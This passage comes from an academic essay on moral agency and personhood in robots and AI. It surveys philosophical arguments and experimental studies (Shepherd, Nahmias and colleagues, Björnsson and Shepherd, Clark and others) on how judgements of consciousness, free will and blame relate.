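Torrance thinks that a consensus about whether robots are conscious could be wrong. He imagines a robot gardener that acts distressed whenever its owner treats it badly. If everyone believed that such robots could suffer when they couldn't, people would waste resources on needs that didn't exist. If everyone denied that the robots could suffer when they could, humans might make vast numbers of them suffer. Neither belief could be mistaken if consensus settled the matter. Torrance also imagines future robots holding a conference to debate whether there is any fact about whether humans are conscious. Most humans listening would be sure that there was, and he thinks that we should take the same view of robots.

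This argument is mainly about patients, since Torrance ties moral status to the capacity for satisfaction and suffering. The conference is less persuasive if the robots are debating whether humans are responsible, because each human listener knows from her own case that she is conscious, but nobody knows in that way that she is responsible. The point about mistakes applies better to agency. In a note on agency, Torrance says that attributing too much responsibility to machines may hide the share that belongs to the people who design and use them, while attributing too little may lead us to blame those people too much and deny the machines credit they deserve. A realist about agency could hold that these are mistakes even if everybody makes them, and could base this on what the machine understood and controlled, without first settling whether it could suffer.

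### Persons who feel nothing

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) base standing on reasoning instead of feeling. They start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which anyone with two "moral powers" is a full and equal member of society. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what is worth doing with one's life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person. They don't believe current systems have these powers or that future ones will acquire them by accident, but they think developers may soon be able to build systems that have them.

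Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are arguing for more than moral patienthood. A person can make claims on others in its own right, whereas pigs, as they remark, have benefited little from nearly everyone agreeing that they are sentient. They are still asking what we would owe such machines, not whether we could blame them. But Rawls's conception of a person includes a sense of justice, which is a large part of what a moral agent needs, so on his conception moral agency is part of what makes someone a person. The friend who wants to show that the robot isn't a moral agent because it isn't a person would have to argue instead that it isn't a person because it isn't a moral agent.

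Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe four ways to respond. We could revise Rawls's conception by adding a sentience requirement, or reject it because it includes machines. If we keep it, we could extend the rights and duties of human persons to machines unchanged, or rethink what persons would owe one another once some of them were machines. Lazar briefly defended rejection in earlier work, but the two now tentatively prefer the last option, because artificial persons would differ from us in what they need to go on existing and in why they cooperate. Rawls meant his conception for politics and kept it free of controversial claims about the mind. People could therefore agree to treat a machine as a fellow citizen and still disagree, as Semler and Véliz would, about whether it understood why cruelty is wrong.

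Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that a person has to last. Rawls's two powers belong to someone over a complete life, so a language model that ran for only a few minutes might have experiences, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. This brings back Locke's question about which past acts belong to whom, and here calling something a person adds information that calling it a moral agent doesn't. Suppose the hospital wipes the care robot's memory every night. While it was lifting the old man, it may have understood his request and been to blame for ignoring it. When the daughter confronts it the next morning, it has the same body and program but remembers nothing. Locke would say that this is not the person who dropped her father, and she might reasonably feel that nobody is left to apologise.

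## Experiments that change the mind described and measure responsibility

Philosophers who argue about zombies rely partly on their intuitions about imaginary cases, and Levy and Madva had opposite intuitions about nearly the same creature. Experimental philosophers and psychologists have presented similar cases to people, most of whom have no training in philosophy. These people's answers bear on the attribution claim, which predicts that people will blame an agent less if they learn it has no mind.

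### Sal and the wallet

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 adults to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like human beings, so that only something like an X-ray could tell them apart. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do, while others read that they do none of these things. One of the machines, Sal, notices that a man has left his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it.

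Participants rated how far they agreed that Sal acted of his own free will, from 1 to 6. The average was 4.98 when Sal was conscious and 2.97 when he wasn't. (The paper prints the scale's labels the wrong way round, but Shepherd treats high numbers as agreement.) This is a very large difference for one paragraph of description to make. Shepherd doesn't give the averages for responsibility, blame, control or whether Sal decided to do it, but he reports that they closely followed the free will ratings.

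The properties-first view predicts this pattern. Free-will ratings were also about the same whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it. If a wish to blame Sal had made people see him as free, they should have rated him as freer when he stole it. But a stolen wallet in a story about the future probably doesn't make anyone very angry, so this is only a weak test of the responsibility-first view.

It is less clear which part of the description mattered. Participants who read about the nonconscious Sal learned both that he felt nothing and that he didn't consciously deliberate. Some may have concluded that he didn't deliberate at all, and people could easily think a machine that doesn't deliberate is unfree, regardless of whether it feels pain. In Levy and Semler's terms, Shepherd meant to remove phenomenal consciousness and may also have removed some access consciousness.

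Shepherd argues that the result is a problem for philosophers who explain free will as responsiveness to reasons. The two versions of Sal behave identically, so they arguably respond to reasons equally well, yet people think only one of them is free. However, participants also gave the nonconscious Sal lower ratings for deciding and for being in control, so they don't seem to have accepted that he had the same abilities as the conscious Sal. More than a quarter of those who read about the nonconscious Sal also denied that it made sense to suppose he could behave just like a human being without being conscious. These people may have imagined a much cruder machine than the one Shepherd described.

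Since all the ratings moved together, the result also fits the single-cluster view, because the description may have changed people's whole impression of Sal.

### A punch from a hand that Jim cannot control

The same paper contains two experiments about Jim, a human who loses $100 at darts and punches the winner, Larry, on the nose. Jim is clearly a conscious being, but the experiments vary whether consciousness played its usual part in the punch. They therefore concern the need for consciousness on a particular occasion, which Semler distinguishes from the need to be a conscious being at all.

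In one version, a neurological defect leaves Jim with no conscious awareness of anything on his right, although his brain still processes what is there. Larry sneers at him from that side and Jim hits him. Participants thought Jim acted less freely than when he consciously saw Larry, but they still tended to agree that he acted of his own free will. Many of them didn't imagine the case as Shepherd intended. Of the 99 who read that Jim couldn't consciously see Larry, 40 said that Jim was aware of punching him, and they rated his free will higher than the other 59 did. Experiments that tell people what kind of mind an agent has generally face this difficulty, because participants can still attribute to the agent a capacity that the description rules out.

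Shepherd then tried a stronger case, in which Jim has no conscious control over his left hand, which unbuttons his shirt while his right hand is buttoning it. Free-will ratings were above 5 when Jim punched Larry with his right hand and below 3 when he used his left. Shepherd also varied Jim's character. In half of the stories he enjoys fighting and has "KILL" tattooed on his fist, and in the rest he gives money to pacifist organisations. The table shows the average ratings for punches with the left hand, on the same six-point scale.

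| | Violent Jim | Peaceful Jim |
|---|---|---|
| Acted of his own free will | 2.91 | 2.14 |
| Decided to punch Larry | 3.06 | 2.03 |
| Morally responsible | 4.03 | 3.37 |
| Deserves blame | 4.23 | 3.20 |

On average, participants denied that violent Jim punched Larry freely, but still leaned towards blaming him. This counts against the view that people blame an agent only after crediting it with free will. Shepherd suggests that the description of violent Jim made people want to blame him, and that this desire distorted their other answers, including the one about whether he decided to throw the punch. If so, the responsibility-first process affected the results of an experiment that Shepherd had designed to measure the effect of consciousness.

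People may also have had a better reason for blaming violent Jim. A man who starts fights for pleasure is partly responsible for becoming someone whose hand throws punches, much as Levy says a sleepwalker may be responsible for having acquired certain routines. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because Shepherd changed Jim's character and let people draw their own conclusions from it.

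### Robots that only appear to feel

Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall tried to find out which aspect of consciousness people care about. They describe two studies in a chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020). They hypothesize that an agent is free only if things matter to it, and that nothing matters to an agent that can't feel emotions. This is a psychological counterpart to the argument that a proper target of blame must be able to feel blame.

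The first study used answers from 324 students at Georgia State University. Some read about robots that look and act just like humans, and others read about humans who did the same things. One character yells when a car door slams on its hand, another frees a dog's paw from a grate, and another tries to choose between two breakfast cereals. Students gave the robots lower ratings for free will, moral responsibility, emotions, sensations and reasoning, with the largest gap for emotions. For most of these capacities, the robots' average ratings were near the middle of the seven-point scale, so many students were probably unsure.

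This shows that people don't judge by behaviour alone, but not what else they use. Humans differ from robots in being conscious, but also in having a living body, a childhood, legal rights and relatives. Nahmias and colleagues divided the students who read about robots by whether they thought the robots had conscious experiences. Those who thought so also credited the robots with more freedom and responsibility. But the students had sorted themselves into these groups, as the researchers acknowledge, so this is the same kind of correlation as in the invented table about the care robot, and any of the three causal diagrams can explain it.

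The researchers also told some students that the robots learned from experience and others that programmers had supplied all the knowledge the robots needed. This made no detectable difference to any rating. That is somewhat surprising, since Courtenage and Sullins both discuss how far a machine's design determines what it does. Perhaps people don't care how a robot gets its knowledge, or perhaps they assume that every robot just follows its program and a few sentences can't persuade them otherwise.

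The second study came closer to the experiment we need. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random and analysed answers from 278 students. Some students read that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions. Others read that the robots process information so that they can do everything humans do, in just the same ways, but only appear to feel. Nahmias and colleagues, unlike Shepherd, didn't say that the nonconscious robots fail to deliberate.

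Students who read that the robots were conscious rated the robots' free will about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (F(1, 274) = 3.89, p = .05). These students didn't hold the robots significantly more morally responsible (F = 0.80). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, so an F near 1 is about what chance would produce.

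We can compare the free-will effects in the two papers using partial eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that the description accounts for after setting aside what the experiment's other factors explain. With two groups, it equals F divided by the sum of F and its second degrees of freedom. Shepherd reports 0.34 for Sal, or 34% of this variation. For the robots, it is 3.89 / (3.89 + 274), or about 0.014 (1.4%).

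One reason for the difference may be that the students didn't fully believe what they read. Those who read that the robots really had sensations rated them only 0.91 of a point higher for sensations than those who read that the robots merely appeared to. If the description barely changed what some students thought about the robots' minds, it couldn't have changed their judgements of responsibility much either. The questions may also have mattered. Sal stole a wallet, while these students judged robots in general and had no particular wrong to blame them for. Some questions were about the robots' share of blame relative to their programmers, and a student could think programmers are mainly to blame whether or not a robot feels anything.

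How each study treated deliberation seems at least as important. Shepherd's description removed both conscious deliberation and feeling, and all his ratings fell sharply. Nahmias and colleagues did not change the robots' information processing, and ratings for reasoning hardly changed (F = 0.55), nor did ratings for responsibility. We would expect this if people care mainly about whether an agent can think about what it is doing, and much less about whether it feels anything. But the two papers differ in too many other ways to establish this. The responsibility result from Nahmias and colleagues also doesn't show that feeling has no effect, because a study that could only just detect an effect on free will could easily have missed a similar one on responsibility.

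### Do perceived emotions explain the effect?

Nahmias and colleagues also used a mediation analysis to investigate why the conscious robots seemed freer. This method divides an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. The intermediate variables were students' ratings of three kinds of feeling: "Strawsonian" emotions, such as guilt, pride and caring about others; basic emotions, such as fear, anger and happiness; and sensations, such as experiencing the sounds in music or the smell of food.

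We calculate how much of the effect passes through each rating by multiplying two numbers: the points the description added to that rating, and the points of free will associated with each extra point on that rating when the description and the other two ratings are held fixed.

| Rating | Points added by the description | Free-will points per extra point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawsonian emotions | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
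| Basic emotions | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.30, and the whole effect was 0.31, so the description had almost no direct effect. The description changed the ratings of sensations most, but those ratings predicted free will only weakly, so they contribute little. Nahmias and colleagues conclude that perceived emotions fully mediate the effect of consciousness on free will. On this account, hearing that the robots are conscious leads people to credit them with emotions, which in turn leads people to see them as free.

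The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions but not the emotion ratings, so the evidence for the step from emotions to free will is only a correlation between two sets of answers from the same students.

An invented example shows how this could mislead us. Suppose that describing a robot as conscious raises emotion ratings by 0.6 and separately raises free-will ratings by 0.3. Suppose also that some people are fonder of robots than others and give them higher ratings for everything, so that among people who read the same description, each extra point for emotions goes with an extra half point for free will. The analysis multiplies 0.6 by 0.5, gets 0.3, and attributes the description's whole effect on free-will ratings to emotions. But in this example the correlation comes from fondness for robots, and nobody concluded that the robot was free because it had emotions.

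Judgements about moral agency could also affect the ratings of Strawsonian emotions that are supposed to explain those judgements. One of the statements about these emotions was that the robots can feel guilt when they do wrong. People might agree with this because they already think of the robots as agents that can do wrong and answer for it.

"Fully mediate" is also too strong for the data. The estimated direct effect was close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.26 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with a direct effect of 0.26, which would be most of the total effect. The researchers tested mediation only for free will, so the analysis doesn't show that people need to credit a robot with emotions before they hold it responsible.

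Nahmias and colleagues suggest that, if later studies support their findings, people care more about an agent's emotions than about its ability to reason. This experiment is poorly suited to comparing the two because the description didn't change how well students thought the robots could reason. A researcher would have to vary reasoning as well.

### What people mean by "conscious"

The experiments assume that people who read that a robot isn't conscious understand this roughly as a philosopher would. Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, doubt this because they think "conscious" in ordinary speech mostly means being awake, being aware and exercising control. The dictionary definitions in their *Supplemental Materials* give this some support, since they include "deliberate; intentional" and being aware of what one is doing. If that is what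 people have in mind, telling them that Sal isn't conscious comes close to telling them that he doesn't know what he is doing. They naturally think he isn't free, but we learn nothing from that about felt experience.

Besides using the word, both Shepherd and Nahmias and colleagues said whether the robots felt pain, saw colours and experienced emotions, but it isn't clear that people group these things together as philosophers do. In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery criticised earlier experiments by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz for failing to show that non-philosophers have the concept of phenomenal consciousness at all. Shepherd notes that other researchers have disputed Sytsma and Machery's own evidence, and he leaves open whether people distinguish phenomenal from access consciousness or treat them as the same. In his story, the nonconscious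 Sal does not "see colors", but he notices a wallet on a table. A philosopher will understand that Sal detects the wallet without any visual experience, but someone else may just be confused.

Sytsma and Snater also ran a study that avoids telling people whether an agent is conscious. They recruited 886 participants from over 100 countries by advertising a free personality test. Each participant imagined that scientists had made a duplicate of them. For some it was an exact physical copy, molecule by molecule. For others it was an android with a perfect computer simulation of their brain. Participants then said how far they agreed with 25 statements about the duplicate, on a seven-point scale. These are some of the averages:

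| The duplicate would… | Android | Physical copy |
|---|---|---|
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 |
| deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 |
| have free will | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| be responsible for its actions | 4.88 | 4.95 |

After a correction for testing many statements at once, only the differences for feeling pain, being alive and deserving human rights were statistically significant. People doubted that the android would feel pain as a physical copy would, but they held the two almost equally responsible. They also rated the two almost equally conscious, which is much easier to explain if "conscious" means something like "aware" than if it means "able to feel things like pain".

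This counts against the claim that people look for felt experience before they consider a machine responsible. The evidence is limited, though, because the android was a copy of the participant's own mind, which people may judge generously. Most participants who reached a strict attention check failed it, although they answered nearly all the statements much as the others did. The difference in free-will ratings would have been close to significant if it had been the only one tested, so we shouldn't treat it as zero.

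The android's average was also about half a point higher for responsibility than for free will. Averages for different statements aren't strictly comparable, since people may find one easier to agree with than another. But the gap is in the same direction as the one for violent Jim, and we wouldn't expect it if people had to be convinced that an agent was free before they held it responsible.

### Souls, choices and the ability to suffer

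In *Bringing free will down to Earth*, Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle (2014) asked people about humans, cyborgs and robots, including whether each had a soul, whether it could choose, and how much blame it deserved for doing wrong. People's judgements of whether an agent could choose and act intentionally predicted how much free will and blame they assigned to it, while their judgements of whether it had a soul added little. Some philosophers and scientists, by contrast, assume that ordinary people connect free will with a soul, or with a power to act independently of cause and effect.

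This helps to explain why people can seriously consider blaming a machine. If they thought only a soul could make an agent responsible, most would presumably rule out the care robot as soon as they learned it was a robot. But they might see an ability to choose in how it behaves. However, Monroe and colleagues measured which abilities people credited and didn't assign them separately, so part of the connection could arise because blaming an agent leads people to credit it with choice. Someone angry with a robot, for example, might insist that it could have chosen differently.

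In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked people to compare the mental capacities of thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, an adult, a robot and God. Most of the differences between the characters fell along two dimensions. The researchers called one "experience", which includes the capacities for hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other "agency", which includes self-control, memory and planning. People rated the baby high on experience and low on agency, and God low on experience and high on agency.

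People thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment if they caused a death, and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience. Sytsma and Snater's android fits this pattern well. People thought it less able to feel pain and less deserving of rights than the physical copy, but about equally responsible. So people seem to draw something like philosophers' distinction between moral agents and moral patients when they make these judgements.

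But the link between agency and punishment is partly built into the measure. The agency dimension includes morality, the ability to tell right from wrong and try to do what is right. People are unlikely to think that characters with this ability deserve less punishment than characters without it. Gray and colleagues also compared existing characters without changing what anyone believed about their minds. Their results therefore suggest which mental capacities people associate with responsibility, but not whether people judge mind or responsibility first.

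### Information that people are given and information they look for

Together, these experiments support the attribution claim better for choice and deliberation than for felt experience. Shepherd's results show that what people learn about an agent's mind can strongly affect how free they think it is, and he reports that blame changes accordingly. When researchers changed how an agent's feelings were described, with less change to its reasoning, people's judgments of responsibility changed little or not at all. None of the experiments isolates personhood. Students judged robots more leniently than humans who did the same things, but that comparison changes almost everything about the agent at once.

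Even a clear effect would leave part of the attribution claim untested. The claim is about how people normally come to see something as a moral agent, but in these experiments a researcher supplies the facts about an agent's mind before asking about responsibility. If we tell drivers that the car that hit them had faulty brakes, they will probably blame its driver less, but this doesn't show that people usually check the other car's brakes before they get angry. Similarly, the daughter on the ward might stop blaming the care robot if an engineer convinced her that it couldn't think, even if she had at first blamed it without considering its mind. Björnsson and Shepherd came closer to studying how people infer an agent's mind for themselves, because they asked people about a machine's consciousness after changing other facts about it.

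An experimenter could at least separate feeling from deliberation by describing four versions of the care robot. The first would weigh the old man's request and feel distress at his pain. The second would weigh it but feel nothing. The third would feel distress, but its arms would follow a fixed schedule that the request couldn't change. The fourth would follow the same schedule and feel nothing. All four would drop him in the same way. If Véliz's view matches how people judge, they should put much blame only on the robot that both feels and deliberates. If Semler's view does, they should blame the deliberating robot without feelings about as much as the one with them, and mostly excuse the one that feels distress but can't stop.

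## Experiments that change the deed or the agent's control and measure the mind seen

A researcher who tells people what goes on inside a machine and then asks whether they blame it is testing only whether beliefs about its mind affect blame. To test the reverse, she has to avoid saying whether the machine feels or chooses freely. She can change what it did, how much control it had, or how much people want to punish it, and then ask them what kind of mind it has. If people hold an agent responsible first and credit it with a mind afterwards, they should see more mind in it when they have more reason to blame it.

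### Deterministic machines seem less conscious

Björnsson and Shepherd asked people to imagine that scientists had built a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being and fits into society with little trouble. Some participants read that its mechanisms, including those we might call its thought, were deterministic, so the same inputs would always lead to the same behaviour. Others read that the mechanisms were indeterministic, so the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the humanoid probably had a conscious mental life, meaning that it consciously saw colours, experienced emotions such as joy or fear, and made decisions.

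The deterministic humanoid scored much lower. Participants may only have been denying that a deterministic machine makes decisions, so in a second study Björnsson and Shepherd removed decisions from the statement and asked only about colours and emotions. The gap remained. A third study added six questions about the humanoid's agency.

| Study | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Share of variation explained |
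|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.54 | 4.17 | 19.7% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 3.98 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 3.08 | 3.71 | 2.8% |

Determinism lowered the ratings every time, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The third study, the largest, found by far the smallest gap. The big gap in the first study may be partly due to chance, or the extra questions may have changed how people answered. Even the indeterministic humanoid never scored much above the middle of the scale, so indeterminism seems to have left people unsure whether the machine was conscious.

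Other participants read about how predictable the humanoid was instead. In one version, the scientists understood it so well that they could usually predict what it would do, and could often arrange situations to make it behave as they wanted. In the other version, they couldn't. This made no significant difference to how conscious participants rated the humanoid. In the first study, the controllable humanoid averaged 3.22 and the uncontrollable one 3.72. In the third study, the controllable one was rated slightly higher.

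These are the average ratings from the third study, on the same scale:

| The humanoid… | Deterministic | Indeterministic | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 | 3.56 | 3.38 |
| has free will | 1.96 | 3.38 | 2.91 | 3.90 |
| deliberates and makes choices | 2.33 | 4.06 | 3.59 | 4.26 |
| acts on its beliefs and desires | 2.54 | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.69 |
| knows right from wrong | 2.64 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 3.62 |
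| is morally responsible | 2.23 | 3.50 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| behaves as it does because of factors outside its control | 5.51 | 4.54 | 5.01 | 4.36 |

Determinism significantly changed every rating, while controllability significantly changed only those for free will, deliberation and outside factors. Björnsson and Shepherd set the controllability results aside in their later analysis because the effects were mostly small. The small effects are interesting, though, because people thought the uncontrollable humanoid had a good deal more free will, yet they didn't think it was more conscious and held it hardly any more responsible.

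When determinism changed, average ratings of free will rose by 1.42 points and those of consciousness by 0.63. If consciousness simply followed free will, the 0.99 rise in free will for the uncontrollable humanoid should have come with a rise of about 0.44 in consciousness, but consciousness fell by 0.18. By the same rough calculation, responsibility should have risen by about 0.89, but it rose by 0.24. With 70 to 80 people in each group, each average could easily be off by a few tenths of a point, so this is only a hint that the other judgements don't simply follow free will. The responsibility result also fits a little awkwardly with Courtenage's view that a machine has an excuse if designers control what it does. Participants read that scientists could often make the controllable humanoid do what they wanted, yet on average they held it only slightly less responsible than the uncontrollable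 one, and the difference wasn't significant.

### Working out which judgement came first

Determinism affected all the judgements in the third study, but this leaves open whether people denied the humanoid consciousness because they thought it unfree, or the reverse. To find out, Björnsson and Shepherd compared causal diagrams with up to 28 arrows linking determinism and the seven judgements. They scored each diagram with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which is lower, and so better, the more closely the diagram fits the answers. The BIC also adds a penalty for each arrow, because otherwise the most complicated diagram would always score best.

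They then measured how much worse the best score became when they ruled out diagrams of a certain kind. They call a difference of 2 to 6 "positive" evidence, 6 to 10 "strong" and more than 10 "very strong". A difference of *d* makes the better diagram roughly e^(d/2) times as probable as the other, if we thought them equally likely beforehand. The odds below come from that formula.

| Claim | BIC difference | Approximate odds |
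|---|---|---|
| At least one judgement about agency directly influences consciousness | 3.6 | 6 to 1 |
| Determinism does not influence consciousness directly | 2.5 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Responsibility does not influence consciousness directly | 4.6 | 10 to 1 |
| Consciousness does not influence responsibility directly | 4.3 | 9 to 1 |

So the most likely explanation is that participants who read about determinism attributed less freedom, choice or moral knowledge to the humanoid, and therefore less consciousness. The comparison couldn't show whether freedom, choice or moral knowledge was responsible, because removing the arrow from any one of them to consciousness hardly changed the best score. There was very strong evidence that consciousness is directly linked in some way to free will, to moral knowledge, and to acting on beliefs and desires. For the last link, people seem to have inferred beliefs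 and desires from consciousness rather than the reverse, and the evidence for this direction was strong.

The results about responsibility count against the simplest versions of both views. The simplest responsibility-first view is that people see the humanoid as conscious because they hold it responsible, and the simplest properties-first view reverses this. The best diagrams contain no arrow in either direction between responsibility and consciousness. But odds of about 10 to 1 are modest for a method that searches a huge number of diagrams, and the results count only against direct links. People could still hold the humanoid responsible, conclude that it has free will, and conclude from this that it is conscious. They could also start from consciousness, infer that the humanoid knows right from wrong, and therefore hold it responsible. That second route is close to Himma's argument, in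 which consciousness matters because free choice and moral knowledge presuppose it.

All these odds also depend on the assumption that the diagrams leave out nothing important. On the single-cluster view this is false, because no diagram included a general impression of the humanoid. Apart from those to the question about outside factors, the answers were closely related, forming a scale with a reliability of about 0.9, as we might expect if people were answering one question in several ways. Björnsson and Shepherd accept that this is possible, and if it is what happened, the differences between the answers may be noise. Determinism would still have made the humanoid seem less conscious, but we could learn very little from the arrows between the judgements.

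Participants may also have pictured a cruder machine than the story describes. A machine that always does exactly the same thing sounds simple, even if the story says it fits into society. Björnsson and Shepherd raise a version of this worry about moral knowledge, since a machine that seems simple may also seem unable to understand right and wrong. They also suggest that people may think of determinism as an outside force that pushes the agent around. Either suggestion would explain the ratings even if no one had considered whether the humanoid deserves blame.

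### A quick impression of agency

Björnsson and Shepherd think their results support the "agency model" that Arico, Fiala and colleagues set out in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (2011). According to this model, people quickly and automatically sort things into agents and non-agents using fairly simple features. They then feel inclined to attribute conscious states to the agents, but typically feel no such automatic inclination towards other things.

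An inclination that people overrule doesn't show up in their answers, so Arico and colleagues measured how long people took to respond. They showed participants pictures of things including insects, plants, vehicles and natural objects that move, and asked them to decide as fast as possible whether each could feel pain, happiness or anger. If seeing a beetle automatically inclines people to answer "yes", those who think beetles feel nothing will need time to resist that inclination before pressing "no". They should press "no" faster for a lorry, because seeing one creates no such inclination.

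Participants credited insects with feelings more often than they credited plants, vehicles or natural objects, as the model predicts. They were also slower to deny feelings to insects than to vehicles or natural objects, but they were slow with plants too. Few people think of a plant as an agent, so perhaps the quick impression is partly of something alive. That would matter for robots, which may look like agents but aren't alive.

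"Agent" also has a much weaker meaning here than in arguments about responsibility. A beetle is an agent in Arico's sense, but nobody holds it responsible for what it does. So the test supports the idea that people see something as an agent before they see it as conscious, but not that they blame it before then.

The evidence is less clear on whether the quick impression survives reflection. In a follow-up, Fiala, Arico and Nichols asked people about a simple robot that picks out a green box. Fewer participants agreed that the robot "saw green" than that it "detected green" or "located the green box". The researchers concluded that when people have time to think, they fall back on the common saying that robots don't have minds. Justin Sytsma found problems with the design, and when he corrected them, about half the answers favoured saying the robot saw green. Björnsson and Shepherd's participants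 also had time to think, and facts about the humanoid's agency still affected how conscious they thought it was.

If people associate agency with consciousness by default, this might explain why philosophers still disagree about zombies. Björnsson and Shepherd suggest, in what they call speculation, that we imagine a zombie by first imagining an agent and then trying to take away its consciousness. We find no contradiction in doing so, but by default we keep attributing consciousness to the agent. Levy might trust the absence of a contradiction, while Véliz trusts the feeling that something is wrong. Either could still be right, because the default could reflect the nature of agency or just be a habit.

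### Does wanting to punish make people believe in free will?

None of these experiments changed anyone's desire to blame. Clark and colleagues tried to change it in their 2014 paper. In one study, they gave some people a story about corruption and others a morally neutral story. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Free will beliefs and motivation to punish*, participants then rated statements such as "People have complete free will" from 1 to 5. Those who had read about corruption agreed more strongly. In a second study, the researchers attributed the effect of an immoral act on belief in free will to a greater desire to punish.

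They also ran a classroom study. After a test, some students received an email saying that someone had found a cheat sheet, while others received one about an ordinary class activity. Those told about the cheating recommended harsher punishments for cheats and scored higher on belief in free will. This is a better test than the corruption story because the students believed the wrong had really happened and might have affected them. In another study, people who had read about immoral behaviour rated research that argues against free will less favourably.

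The last of the five studies compared countries and found that belief in free will was higher where there was more crime and more homicide. This is weak evidence, since countries with high murder rates also differ from others in wealth, religion and government. Correlations like this can also suggest the opposite order, in which the belief comes first. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* reports that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to be more punitive, and suggests that the belief makes wrongdoers seem to deserve punishment. Both explanations could be partly right.

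Clark's dissertation adds findings that fit the explanation that people see more freedom when they want to punish. People rated wicked historical figures as having had more freedom of choice than good ones. Thinking about someone else's immoral act led them to see that person as freer, but thinking about their own immoral act didn't lead them to see themselves as freer. Most of us want to punish other people more than ourselves. But we also know more about the pressures we were under, so this difference might come mostly from that knowledge.

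These studies measure both *attributions* of free will to a particular agent and *beliefs* about whether people in general have it, which are easy to confuse. The daughter in the hospital makes an attribution when she insists that the care robot could have stopped. She could be furious with the robot and credit it with free choice without changing her belief about people in general. The responsibility-first view of moral agency is mainly about attributions.

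### Replications and a rival explanation

Monroe and Ysidron (2021), in *Not so motivated after all?*, repeated Clark's experiments and again found that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does something neutral. But they found no sign that witnessing immoral behaviour makes people believe more strongly in free will.

Monroe and Ysidron explain this without appealing to a desire to punish. Most people expect others to follow the rules, so when a man breaks one, we suppose that he must have really wanted to. Pushing to the front of a bus queue reveals much more about a man's desires than waiting his turn does. On this account, we see the man who pushes in as freer because we see more of what he wants, and we would say the same of someone who let the whole queue go ahead of him. Monroe and Ysidron add that people who call an act free usually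 mean that the agent acted on his own desires and could overcome what stood in his way, not that they are making a claim about metaphysics.

Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019), in *Motivated free will belief*, answered with 14 new studies of 4,014 people and three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. They found an average correlation of 0.25 for attributions of free will and 0.13 for general beliefs about it. Some measures of free will also contain questions about moral responsibility, which would make an angry reader score higher regardless of her views on free will. When they removed these, the correlation for beliefs was still 0.12.

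The invented table about the care robot can show how large these effects are. If its correlation were 0.25 instead of 0.64, 125 in every 200 people who blamed the robot would see a mind in it, compared with 75 in every 200 who didn't blame it. With a correlation of 0.13, the numbers would be 113 and 87. So immoral acts seem to make people see the wrongdoer as freer, but many people would have given the same answer anyway.

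The effect also depended heavily on how researchers measured it and what they compared. Monroe and Ysidron had mixed the questions about free will with three other sets of questions, and studies that did this found an average correlation of 0.04. Shorter and more immediate measures gave correlations between 0.09 and 0.28. Anger may well fade while someone works through a long questionnaire, but an effect that fades so quickly can't be a large part of why people believe in free will for most of their lives.

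The correlation for attributions was 0.30 in studies that compared a bad act with a neutral one, but only 0.05 in studies that compared two bad acts. Clark and her co-authors point out that the average rises if we leave out the second group and the studies with the long questionnaire. There is some reason to do so, because two bad acts may both make people want to punish, which leaves less of a difference to detect. Still, the theory seems to imply that people who want to punish one wrongdoer more than another will usually see him as freer, and the evidence is weakest on this point. Perhaps any wrong worth punishing is enough to make people see a free choice, however strongly they want to punish it. Or perhaps neutral acts are the exception, because people have little reason to think about the choices of a man doing something dull.

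Against Monroe and Ysidron, Clark and colleagues report that the effect appeared in eight studies in which participants rated the bad act as no more of a departure from the norm than the comparison act. If norm-breaking fully explained the effect, it should have disappeared in those studies. This is their best reply, although it depends on participants separating "unusual" from "wrong" well in their ratings. In the published version, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), they say that the evidence is "not dispositive" but that much of it seems to support them.

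Later research hasn't settled the dispute. In *The Impact of Perceived Morality, Normality, and Agency on Free Will Attributions*, Walsh (2024) found that people see more free will in praiseworthy acts as well as in blameworthy ones, which a desire to punish can't explain. But she also found that people often saw expected behaviour as freer than unexpected behaviour, especially when the situation could have forced the agent to do something unexpected. This is a problem for Monroe and Ysidron's view, at least if it holds that any unexpected behaviour seems freer. A cashier who hands over the money in the till at gunpoint is doing something unusual, but nobody thinks the threat makes her act freer.

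Clark, Shniderman and colleagues (2018), in *Are morally good actions ever free?*, found that people attribute more free will to bad acts than to good ones, which is some evidence that an act's badness has an extra effect of its own. Everett, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that conservatives and liberals (in the American sense) attributed different amounts of free will to the same act depending on who performed it. If the act is the same, its consequences can't explain the difference. Partisans may want to blame their opponents more, but they may also have different ideas of what their opponents usually want.

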